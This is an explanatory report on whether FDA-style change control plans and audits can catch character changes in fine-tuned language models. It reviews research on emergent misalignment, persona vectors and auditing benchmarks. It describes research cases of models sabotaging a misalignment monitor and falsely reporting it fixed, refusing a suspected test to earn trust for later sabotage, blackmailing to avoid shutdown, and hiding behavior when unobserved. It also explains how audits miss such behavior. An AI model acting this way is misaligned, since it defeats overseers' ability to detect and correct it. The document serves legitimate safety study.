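A teacher model's traits transfer much more strongly to a student that shares its base model, but a shared base isn't strictly necessary, at least in small models. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that in one case a separately trained model from the same family acquired a trait just as strongly, so whether a shared base is needed may depend on how the teacher passes on the information.

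A better inspection might still miss the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched their frequencies, and in some small models this preserved 40 to 92% of the effect. An inspector could measure those frequencies but would have no obvious way to tell that they stood for an animal. Knowing the teacher's traits might not reveal what the student had learned either. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often gained more of a related preference than of the one their teacher had.

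Recording where the data came from would be more practical. A protocol could require developers to state which model generated any synthetic training data, what training or instructions that model had received, and whether it shares a base with the model they are changing. This matters when a company fine-tunes a model on examples that the same model wrote, which is a common practice. Data written by people or by an unrelated model carries less of this risk, though it can still weaken refusals.

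### Methods that limit or reverse the spread

Misaligned models can recover quickly. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on the same amount of correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%, even though health advice is unrelated to insecure code. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehavior became less common, but some remained more common than before the insecure-code training.

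Dubiński and colleagues tested the same idea with up to 10,000 examples of good conversation. The extra training removed most of the misalignment, both on the standard questions and on prompts that asked for answers in the form of computer code, as in the harmful training data. Misaligned answers were about ten times as common on the code prompts, but still only 0.41% of responses to them.

Rao and colleagues at first saw an even faster recovery, after only 40 examples of safe financial advice, and the recovered model resisted later attempts to make it misaligned. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. The experiment shows that a superficial property of the data can easily make a repair look better than it is, though it doesn't refute the OpenAI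 result, because it used a different model and different data.

Mixing good data into the training from the start is less reliable than it looks. Dubiński and colleagues combined insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions and tested the models with and without the code-style prompt:

| Insecure code in the training data | Model | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, code-style prompt |
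|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The models learned from the good data when to behave well, but their behavior changed much less in settings that resembled the bad data. The researchers call this conditional misalignment, and something ordinary can trigger it. A model trained on a mixture of normal recipes and poisonous fish recipes gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages about being bored on a fishing trip and to none about being bored on a road trip.

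Another method, inoculation prompting, adds to the training examples an instruction that asks for the bad behavior, such as telling the model that it is malicious. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad answers, training should change the model's default character less. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a reduction from about 20% to 3% in a small version of GPT-4.1. However, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that the models had still learned the behavior and would show it if told that they were evil. Dubiński and colleagues triggered it with harmless instructions, including one to be a direct and honest assistant. Training on answers that the model had written itself reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

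Kaczér and colleagues compared several methods that a company could build into a fine-tuning service. They checked whether each one prevented broad misalignment and whether the model could still learn what the customer wanted. One method penalizes the new model for departing from the original one's answers:

total loss = task loss + λ × (difference from the original model)

The "difference" is between the probabilities that the two models assign to each piece of text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty prevented most of the broad misalignment but interfered with an arithmetic task that required the model to behave very differently from before. A technique that works on the model's internal activity also prevented misalignment in ordinary fine-tuning, but it could stop the model from learning through rewards.

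The best method overall was to add selected ordinary conversations to the fine-tuning data. Kaczér and colleagues first made several misaligned models from other datasets. They then selected good answers to which these models assigned much lower probabilities than the original model did. They left out refusals because these had made the fine-tuned model less coherent. Training on the selected answers counteracts a bad persona most strongly. The selected data preserved the customer's task better than the penalty did and worked better than randomly chosen conversations. However, Kaczér and colleagues did not test the method for conditional misalignment in the way Dubiński and colleagues did, and their models were fairly small.

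*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that adding the model's reports about itself to the training data is also promising. In GPT-4.1 trained on unpopular artistic tastes, which also cause some misalignment, these reports worked better than either ordinary conversations or inoculation prompting. At the highest proportion tested, the customer had to train on 50% more examples.

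### What a modification protocol could require

A good protocol could include several of these methods, since a developer that runs its own fine-tuning service controls the training settings and can add data. For openly released models, Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the license could require a particular training method, or safety checks before anyone releases a fine-tuned version. They acknowledged that such terms would be hard to enforce.

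Stopping training early is the easiest requirement to justify. A developer could save copies of the model at regular intervals, test each one on the task and on general behavior, and release the earliest that meets the task's acceptance criterion. This requires little beyond the extra tests. When a customer can't see intermediate copies, a lower learning rate may help. In Schreiber and Goldstein's test on GPT-4o, lowering the rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

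A protocol could also include a matched control when a change is important enough. The developer would train a second version on the same requests, with answers known to be good, and compare the two versions. This would separate the effect of the customer's answers from the effect of fine-tuning itself. But many customers have only one set of answers, and writing a second set might cost more than the fine-tuning.

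Early stopping failed for medical advice, and results differ between models and even between random seeds, so the developer would still have to test each variant. But requiring a particular training method can make that test less informative. Mixing in good data lowered misalignment on the standard questions far more than in settings that resembled the bad data. Suppose a protocol required this method and accepted any variant that gave misaligned answers to fewer than 1% of the standard questions. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code would pass, but it would give misaligned answers a quarter of the time when asked to write its answers as code. The protocol would need prompts modeled on each customer's training data, so the acceptance test could not be exactly the same for every variant.

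## Experiments on whether tests detect a changed character

The unpredictable effects of fine-tuning would matter little if a test could reliably identify the variants that had changed for the worse. Change control plans for medical devices rely on such a test. Whether the same approach could work for character depends on how well the available tests detect such changes.

### What would fill each part of the test

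A test of a retrained device needs a reference standard, data that the developers haven't seen, and performance measures tied to safe use. The FDA asks manufacturers how their measures show that the modified device is safe to use, and which challenging cases they will include. A test of the patient monitor could meet all of these requirements. The reference standard is whether each patient became unstable, the manufacturer can set aside records from other hospitals, and missing fewer unstable patients is close to what makes an alarm safe.

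For character, the unseen data would be scenarios that the developer has not used in training. The measures would be rates of behavior such as deception or sabotage in situations that resemble the model's real work. Developers can provide both, at least roughly. But they have no settled reference standard, because no examination establishes a model's true character the way a biopsy establishes a diagnosis. Anthropic, which develops Claude, calls it "enormously challenging" even to measure whether research on making models behave as intended has succeeded.

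Most experiments, like those on emergent misalignment, instead use another language model as the judge. It rates only the answer, not the disposition behind it, and it can be wrong. The FDA raises the same problem for devices when it asks whether the errors of an imperfect reference standard are correlated with the device's errors. If a panel of clinicians misses the same faint fractures as a device, the device will look more accurate than it is. A language model used as a judge may well share some of the tested model's errors, especially if both come from the same developer.

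Researchers can test audits by training a model to have a particular bad behavior and giving it to auditors who don't know what the behavior is. Since the researchers know what it is, they can count how often the auditors miss it. The miss rates apply to other models only if bad character that arises by accident is about as easy to find as bad character that someone planted.

### Reading traits from a model's internal activity

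A test can examine a model's internal activity as well as its output. In a post about catching "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only on a particular cue, Anthropic suggested that it may be very hard for a deceptive model to avoid "thinking" about deception. If so, its internal activity could reveal the deception even when its output looks innocent.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues developed a way to look for such signs, which they called persona vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from nothing more than a description of a trait in ordinary language. An automated procedure collects answers that show the trait and answers that don't, and records the model's internal activity for each. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

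*v* = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

To find out whether fine-tuning has moved a model toward the trait, a developer can run the original and the variant on the same neutral questions. If *h* is a model's average activity on those questions, then:

drift = (*h* of the variant − *h* of the original) · *v* / ‖*v*‖

Chen and colleagues found that the distance the activity had moved in the trait's direction correlated strongly with how much the fine-tuned model showed the trait, according to *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026). They also proposed applying the vectors to training data to flag suspicious datasets before anyone trains on them.

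The vectors seem to capture something specific. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared them with random directions and with vectors made from the same answers with shuffled labels. Adding a real vector to a model's activity changed the trait 3 to 10 times as much as adding either substitute. However, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) concludes that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal, so drift along the flattery vector, for example, could partly reflect a change in what the model refuses.

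Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested how well the vectors screen training data. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into datasets by how wrong the answers were. With the mathematics data, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers got worse. The vectors' readings for dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism rose too. These readings were already higher for the worse datasets before training, so a developer could have used them as a warning.

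In the next, harder experiment, the researchers chose 12 facts that the model knew and wrote two datasets contradicting each one. For the first dataset, they instructed a model to assert the false claim and never admit that it was false. For the second, they gave the model a coherent story in which the claim was true. They removed the instructions and stories before training, leaving only the questions and answers. For 11 of the 12 facts, the first dataset caused more misalignment than the second.

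The persona vectors detected that both kinds of data were false, but not how much harm each would do. Both kinds scored higher than matching true data on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, by similar amounts. Filters for harmful content did no better. They flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets, although they caught 76 to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

Another internal measurement predicted the harm better, but only after training. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to estimate how strongly the model still represented the original fact as true. With one exception, the models that kept asserting what they internally represented as false were the most misaligned. A developer must know which fact has changed to use this measurement.

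Persona vectors also require access to the model's internal activity, which the developer has but an outside evaluator may not. Someone has to choose the traits in advance, as Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out, so an unanticipated trait has no vector. A protocol might well reuse the original model's vectors to check its variants, but *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open whether the pattern it found with such vectors persists after fine-tuning.

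### Audits of models with planted behaviors

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its developers scored it and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that audited the model discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Human auditors are scarce and can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so researchers have built auditing agents, which are language models that question another model and report what they find. An agent in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviors.

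In *AuditBench*, a much larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They planted each behavior in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it. They then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

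| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Chat | 35.5% |
| Many passages of plain text for the model to continue | Input without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many messages that the model writes as if it were the user | Input without the usual roles | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the auditor supplies | Control over the start of an answer | 51.6% |
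| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | Chat | 30.9% |
| A version of the model steered toward honesty | Internal activity | 22.3% |

In the three most successful setups, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the agent used the same techniques without that help, it did no better than with chat alone. Steering models toward honesty backfired because they often reported misalignment they didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

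The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of investigations when the model had learned its behavior from documents and had weaker training against confessing. The average fell to 22.2% when the model had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing, and in that case no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Customers usually fine-tune on example conversations, which resembles the second case, though few would also train a model to hide what it had learned.

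These success rates would overstate how well an acceptance test would do, because the agent knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. Every model in the benchmark also had a planted behavior, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless one. A protocol needs both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, since a test that rejects most good variants is of little use to a developer.

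Discovery rates also varied widely between behaviors, which an average doesn't show. Using only chat, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but it found a hostility to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 investigations of one model. Repeating an audit mainly helps with behaviors the auditor already finds fairly often. If attempts were independent, three of them would find a behavior with a 35.5% chance of discovery per attempt about 73% of the time, but would find one with a 1 in 16 chance only about 18% of the time.

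Access to the model's internals sometimes helped. A tool that breaks internal activity into recognizable topics raised the discovery rate for the hostility to regulation from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, although supplying the openings of answers raised it to 15 in 16. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) found internal features linked to three planted objectives in each of two models, and suppressing those features eliminated the behavior. However, its researchers used prompts that already produced the behavior, so they knew where to look. Internal comparisons may be more useful for variants than for new models, because the evaluator can compare a variant with the original. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that an agent could infer what a model had been fine-tuned on much better from before-and-after differences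 in activity than from prompting alone. Identifying the subject of the training does not by itself show how the training changed the model's character.

### Why an average score can miss a saboteur

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs on its own models before release. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic but did not train them to evade audits. In one transcript, a user asks one of these models to repair a program that monitors AI output for signs of misalignment. The model replaces the program's lists of warning signs with empty lists and reports that the program is fixed.

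An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts across the three saboteurs and two benign models. A human researcher who did not know which was which then had two hours to examine the results, and classified all five correctly. This is weak evidence of a high detection rate, because an auditor who catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in twenty.

On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one saboteur. It had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but more general misbehavior obscured those findings in the overall summary and the average scores. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. A protocol with an acceptance criterion for the average score would have discarded the most useful information in the audit.

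Using Anthropic's released Sonnet 4.5 as the reference would not have helped much either. All five models, including the two harmless variants, had clearly worse misalignment scores than the released model. A strict comparison with it, like the one the FDA recommends for devices, would have rejected both harmless variants along with every saboteur. The developer could loosen the criterion with a non-inferiority margin, but a margin wide enough to pass the harmless variants would also have passed two saboteurs.

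### Behavior that depends on conditions

One of the behaviors planted in *AuditBench* models is to give only positive feedback when the user is a researcher at Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this behavior through chat alone. When the agent could have the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. These traces of the model's training revealed the condition without the agent having to guess it, and the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

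Other conditional behavior is harder to detect. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. One stopped warning users about obvious dangers under that condition. For each model, they trained a control that always behaved well. They then tried ten standard methods of eliciting hidden behavior, collecting 100 answers from each model per method. These methods exposed hidden behavior in the misbehaving models no more often than they appeared to in the controls.

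Kane and colleagues did find a test that worked, which was to fine-tune the models further. They trained each one on 450 blatant examples of the suspected behavior, without the triggering condition, but let the training adjust only a small share of the parameters. A model that already had the behavior learned to show it everywhere faster than its control did. To compare models and behaviors, they calculated

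recovered share = score after training a fraction of the parameters / score after training all of them

Training 5% of the adjustable parameters recovered 0.64 of a Qwen model's tendency to falsely claim it had run code. It recovered 0.00 of two behaviors the model was not known to have, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs.

This method works best with a comparison model that lacks the behavior, and under a change plan the original model can often fill that role. In another test, the method distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from the Qwen model they came from, even though the training examples were only related to the planted behaviors. But an evaluator must be able to train the variant and already suspect a particular behavior. The evaluator must also find the right range of parameters to train, because training too few taught the models nothing and training too many erased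 the difference. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

The conditions that change a model's behavior don't have to be deliberate. Dubiński and colleagues found that some variants behave well on standard questions and badly on prompts resembling their training data. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often in a fictional scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

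### Models that recognize a test

Unlike a heart monitor, a language model can respond differently during a test if something in the prompt suggests an evaluation. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues, examines the ability to recognize evaluations, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

One of Treutlein and colleagues' transcripts shows how a saboteur model could defeat a test. A user pressed the saboteur to release another AI model outside the company without permission. The saboteur reasoned that the request might be a test, in which case refusing could build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later, and it refused. An evaluator who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behavior, but the written reasoning revealed the motive. The researchers had trained this model on documents about its own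 sabotage, so the transcript doesn't show that ordinary variants reason like this. They also list as a limitation that they did not train any saboteur specifically to recognize audits.

Evaluation awareness adds a reason to keep test data separate. The FDA's advice concerns developers who might tune a device to the test. A language model may also have been trained on descriptions of the test, because developers train models on internet text and researchers publish their scenarios there. To avoid this, Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models that had completed pre-training before Anthropic published the scenarios. An evaluator who relied on published scenarios would need new ones for later models. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) warns that what an automated auditor elicits can also depend on the context it is given, so a protocol would have to specify the auditor's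 instructions as carefully as the questions.

### Training on cases like the test

A model's developer knows what the test is even when the model doesn't recognize it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers tried to correct a failure they had found in Claude 4 models. In fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

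Kutasov and colleagues first generated thousands of dilemmas like those in the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers that resisted the temptation to misbehave. With about 10,000 such examples, the average rate of misbehavior on the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data brought it to about 1%. But this training did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much less common.

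A dataset about one twenty-eighth the size produced a similar improvement on the tests. In its examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. These look quite different from the tests, where the model itself is tempted. A model trained on this data also did better in the broader audit, so the same test score meant different things depending on how the developer had achieved it.

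Released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

This is a serious problem for change plans because their acceptance criteria are fixed and known in advance. For a device, fixed criteria are useful because the manufacturer can't lower the standard after seeing a bad result. Training a monitor to catch more unstable patients also makes it a better monitor, provided the result holds on new patients. The FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* treats overfitting to a reused test set as the main danger. Fresh test cases solve that problem but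 not the one Kutasov and colleagues found, because their developers trained on new dilemmas of the same kind as those in the test and would probably have passed with fresh ones too.

A rough calculation shows how much less effective a test can become in this way. If one variant in ten has a bad character, and a test rejects 80% of the bad variants and passes 95% of the good ones, about 2.3% of those that pass are bad. If developers train all their variants on cases similar to those in the test, and it now rejects only 10% of the bad ones, about 9.5% of those that pass are bad, compared with 10% without a test.

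A protocol could fix the threshold and auditing procedure in advance but keep whole categories of scenarios secret. It could also require developers to disclose any training on cases that resemble the published ones. Developers would then be less certain whether a planned change would pass, and that certainty is one of the attractions of a change plan. They could keep it for narrow failures. Kutasov and colleagues think it sensible to train directly against a specific jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards, because the test and the problem are then nearly the same thing.

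### Several tests and monitoring in use

A developer could combine a behavioral audit, internal measurements and a human review, then monitor the model in use. Anthropic already makes overall judgments of this sort. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a later catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". The report drew partly on the company's audits, and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed it independently.

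Combining tests helps more when they fail on different models. Three independent tests that each miss 42% of bad variants would together miss only about 7%, but if all three miss the same variants, they still miss 42%. *AuditBench* offers some evidence that tools can complement each other. With Petri's summaries, the agent recognized excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 for chat alone, but it did much worse on animal welfare. None of the added tools helped much with the hardest models.

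The known miss rates come from small experiments or from behaviors that researchers planted:

| Audit | Missed |
|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, human teams | 1 of 4 teams |
| Anthropic's auditing agent | 3 of 10 behaviors |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat alone | 64.5% of investigations |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 42.0% of investigations |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, hardest models, all tools | 77.8% of investigations |
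| Treutlein and colleagues, agent alone | 2 of 3 saboteurs |
| Treutlein and colleagues, human with agent | 0 of 3 saboteurs |

The rate at which auditors miss bad character that arises by accident is unknown, because nobody knows how many such models they have passed. It could be lower than these figures, because most variants were not trained to conceal their character. It could also be higher, because a narrowly planted behavior may be easier to find than one that emerges diffusely, as Sheshadri and colleagues note.

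Monitoring can catch some of the problems that audits miss, because real users create far more situations than any audit could, including ones that testers fail to imagine. Treutlein and colleagues' experience suggests that developers should review the worst conversations as well as the averages. For a variant that answers questions about deliveries, such monitoring may well be enough, even if audits miss 40% of bad variants. Few of these variants are likely to be bad in a way that matters, each mistake does limited harm, and customers complain.

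The argument is much weaker when a variant can do serious damage before anyone notices, or can interfere with the monitoring. The saboteur emptied the lists of warning signs, which an audit should catch, but which would also stop later monitoring from catching the sabotage. A developer who gives a variant that kind of access can't count monitoring as an independent second test.

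## Applying change plans to generative AI and to changes made by others

Regulators have only begun to consider change plans for products built on language models. The main document is the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released on August 18, 2026, with 26 questions for the public. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and it changes no policy. The FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, a commentary for device companies, Lenz (2026) thinks the ideas about testing before release fit existing processes, while controls after release may need new powers. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

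### Intended use when a device can discuss anything

Every change plan keeps a device within its intended use, so it must be clear what that use covers. This is easy for the feeding-tube detector, because it reports only on feeding tubes unless someone trains it to report on something else. A conversational device can be asked about anything and may answer. FDA slides for a 2024 advisory meeting list open-ended inputs and outputs as a reason a product's intended use is hard to define.

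Open-ended inputs also make testing harder. The usual method is to run software on a representative sample of what it will encounter. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's concern that for generative AI the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

The FDA suggests rating each function of a device on two scales. One measures how independently the function acts, which ranges from giving information to directing someone to do something, acting under supervision, and acting alone. The other measures how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) relays examples from the agency in which suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk but advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency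 department is high risk, even though both outputs are only text.

A conversation can move along the first scale. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA considers an output more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words like "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive.

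An update could therefore take a device outside its intended use without anyone deciding to do so. Suppose a manufacturer replaces the language model in a device that explains diabetes to patients, and after six or seven messages the new model tends to tell them how to adjust their insulin. The label hasn't changed, and the manufacturer hasn't added a function. The difference would show up only in tests with long conversations.

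The FDA's paper proposes such a test as one of its benchmarks. It would check whether a device stays within its scope when users try to trick or emotionally manipulate it, or when a conversation drifts, and it would count excessive refusals as failures. Whether a model keeps to its role under pressure is part of its character, so the agency would be testing a disposition as well as accuracy. The test would have the same weaknesses as other tests of character. For example, a developer can train a model on similar conversations.

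### Testing the finished device

The FDA borrows its overall approach from the way medicine evaluates doctors. An examining board tests a doctor on a range of abilities, not on every case they might meet, and then has the doctor practice under supervision. The FDA's version, which it calls a competency-based approach, has two parts.

The first is benchmarking, which means running the device through large sets of test cases without patients. Innolitics lists ten areas to test, including recognizing emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, and giving consistent answers to reworded questions. The manufacturer would set the scoring method and acceptance criteria in advance. Experts independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer would judge the answers, and the FDA would expect any language model used as a judge to be equally independent.

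In the second part, clinical confirmation, the manufacturer would check the device under realistic conditions. It could test the device on past patient records, run it alongside normal care with its output hidden from staff, use actors, have clinicians review real cases, or conduct a full study. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA does not expect every device to need a full study.

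Both parts apply to the finished device as patients or clinicians will use it. Good results for the foundation model alone would probably not be enough because, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (WSGR) explains, the device's behavior also depends on its prompts, its safeguards, the documents it retrieves and its user interface. Testing the finished product is sensible for a device, and it makes the task much smaller. If a model answers only questions about wound care and has no access to other systems, most of its character will rarely affect its answers. But someone who approves a general-purpose model for thousands of unknown uses has no finished product to test.

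The comparison with doctors has two weaknesses. Exams work for people partly because someone who can answer hard questions about drug interactions can usually answer easy ones too, and it isn't clear that this holds for language models. A supplier can also replace the model behind a device overnight, while a doctor changes little from week to week.

Lenz's more basic objection is that the FDA does not discuss how a manufacturer should write requirements for a product whose output varies and that may change continuously. Acceptance criteria for a device normally come from its design requirements, so until that is settled, a manufacturer could agree to re-test its device after every change without knowing what score it should reach.

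### Updates that the manufacturer did not make

The first round of testing would serve as a baseline. After changing the model, the prompts, the safeguards or another component, the manufacturer could rerun the same benchmarks to see whether the device had become worse. The FDA names change plans as one way to manage such updates. Hall Render notes that changes to generative AI may be hard to specify fully in advance. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency is considering options ranging from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to FDA authorization before each change.

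Some updates would come from the foundation model's developer. A company that builds a device on someone else's model may not know what data the developer used for an update or even which abilities the developer was trying to improve. The company would struggle to write the description of modifications, because it could say only that it will replace the current model with the developer's next version.

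That entry might be acceptable for a narrow device. The plan for SleepStageML already allows a switch to a different model architecture, which is tolerable because experts can check the output. If a language model only converted doctors' notes into billing codes or a short list of diagnoses, the manufacturer could likewise treat a supplier's update as a black box that either passes or fails testing. The entry is much harder to defend for a device that gives open-ended advice.

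The manufacturer must also control when the update happens. A change plan requires a new version to pass testing before release, but if the supplier changes a hosted model without notice, patients start using the new version before the manufacturer has tested it. According to Covington, the FDA asks what contracts and technical controls could prevent this. The most obvious safeguard is version pinning, in which the supplier agrees to keep serving one version until the customer chooses to move. Pinning only postpones the problem if the supplier later retires that version, because the manufacturer must then find another model that passes or take its device off the market.

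Where pinning isn't available, a manufacturer can still look for unannounced changes. In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough. How well this works depends on the number of cases. Suppose a device makes a serious error in 1% of cases and an update doubles that rate. If the manufacturer runs 500 fresh cases a night and investigates whenever it sees ten or more errors, it has about a 54% chance of noticing the change on the first night and about a 90% chance within three nights. It will also have a false alarm about once a month. This would work well for a device whose errors are common and easy to score, but it would not reveal a rare behavior that the nightly cases never trigger.

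Lenz points out a related gap in device quality rules. Manufacturers must verify a device again when its design changes, but the performance of generative AI may drift without any distinct change.

### What a foundation model's developer could tell the FDA

A device manufacturer often can't give the FDA much information about a foundation model because the developer keeps it confidential. Suppliers of other components can already send confidential information directly to the FDA in a master file. With the supplier's permission, a manufacturer can refer to the file without seeing it. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to gel capsules. The capsule maker may not want to share its ingredients with the drug company, but the FDA needs to know them.

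One question in the paper is whether developers should be able to file such documents for foundation models. Hall Render lists what one might contain: the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, known failures, results for different groups of patients, safeguards, and commitments about updates. One file could support many devices, so the FDA would not have to gather the same information repeatedly. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective.

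A master file could help with unannounced updates if the developer promised in it to give notice of changes. It could also help reviewers decide what to test. If the developer disclosed that an update had changed how the model refuses requests, a manufacturer's protocol could include more test cases on refusals. But a promise to announce changes wouldn't limit which changes the developer could make.

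The larger difficulty is that filing would be voluntary. Innolitics quotes the FDA as acknowledging that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Medical devices are probably a small part of a large developer's business, and device makers may have little bargaining power. Device makers could favor developers that file, as Innolitics hopes, but this would work only if several models were good enough for the device.

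### Accepting more uncertainty before release

The paper's most consequential question may be whether the FDA should sometimes accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. WSGR describes three forms of monitoring. The manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after events such as a model update. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations, and the manufacturer could watch for a gradual decline in performance.

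Innolitics strongly supports the exchange. It argues that a study before release tests one version of a model in one group of patients, months before anyone uses the product, and costs the company money before it has any sales. Monitoring continues as the model and its users change. Innolitics sells regulatory services to companies that would benefit from the exchange, but its argument has some force for a product that may soon change.

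The proposed exchange would go further than a change plan because the first version could go on sale with less evidence. Under a plan, the first version must already be safe and effective by itself. Change plans are therefore not a precedent for releasing a language model early and improving it later.

It is uncertain whether the FDA would accept this exchange. Lenz notes that existing guidance says evidence gathered after release can sometimes fill gaps, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such evidence. Monitoring may also be weaker than the exchange requires. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards "are still looser than they should be" and that vendors don't always keep their products working well.

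### What the commenters asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they gave conflicting advice.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales in principle but calls for objective criteria for placing a device on them. Without such criteria, similar products might receive different ratings, and companies might design around the rating boundaries instead of the risks. The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability, and proposes testing devices on the specific tasks they should perform. In a change plan, a protocol that names twenty tasks is easier to repeat after an update than one that tries to establish general competence, but it is more likely to miss a change outside those tasks.

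Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of their tools, because they see the companies as best equipped to evaluate them. The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, called for oversight based on risk.

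The hospitals' argument is strongest when a change comes from a supplier. A hospital can't be expected to notice that a model has changed, let alone find out why. But the device's manufacturer may be in nearly the same position if it rents the model from another company. The FDA's approach places the duty on the manufacturer, which at least gives hospitals one company to hold responsible. The manufacturer then has to secure stable versions and notice of updates through its contract with the model's supplier.

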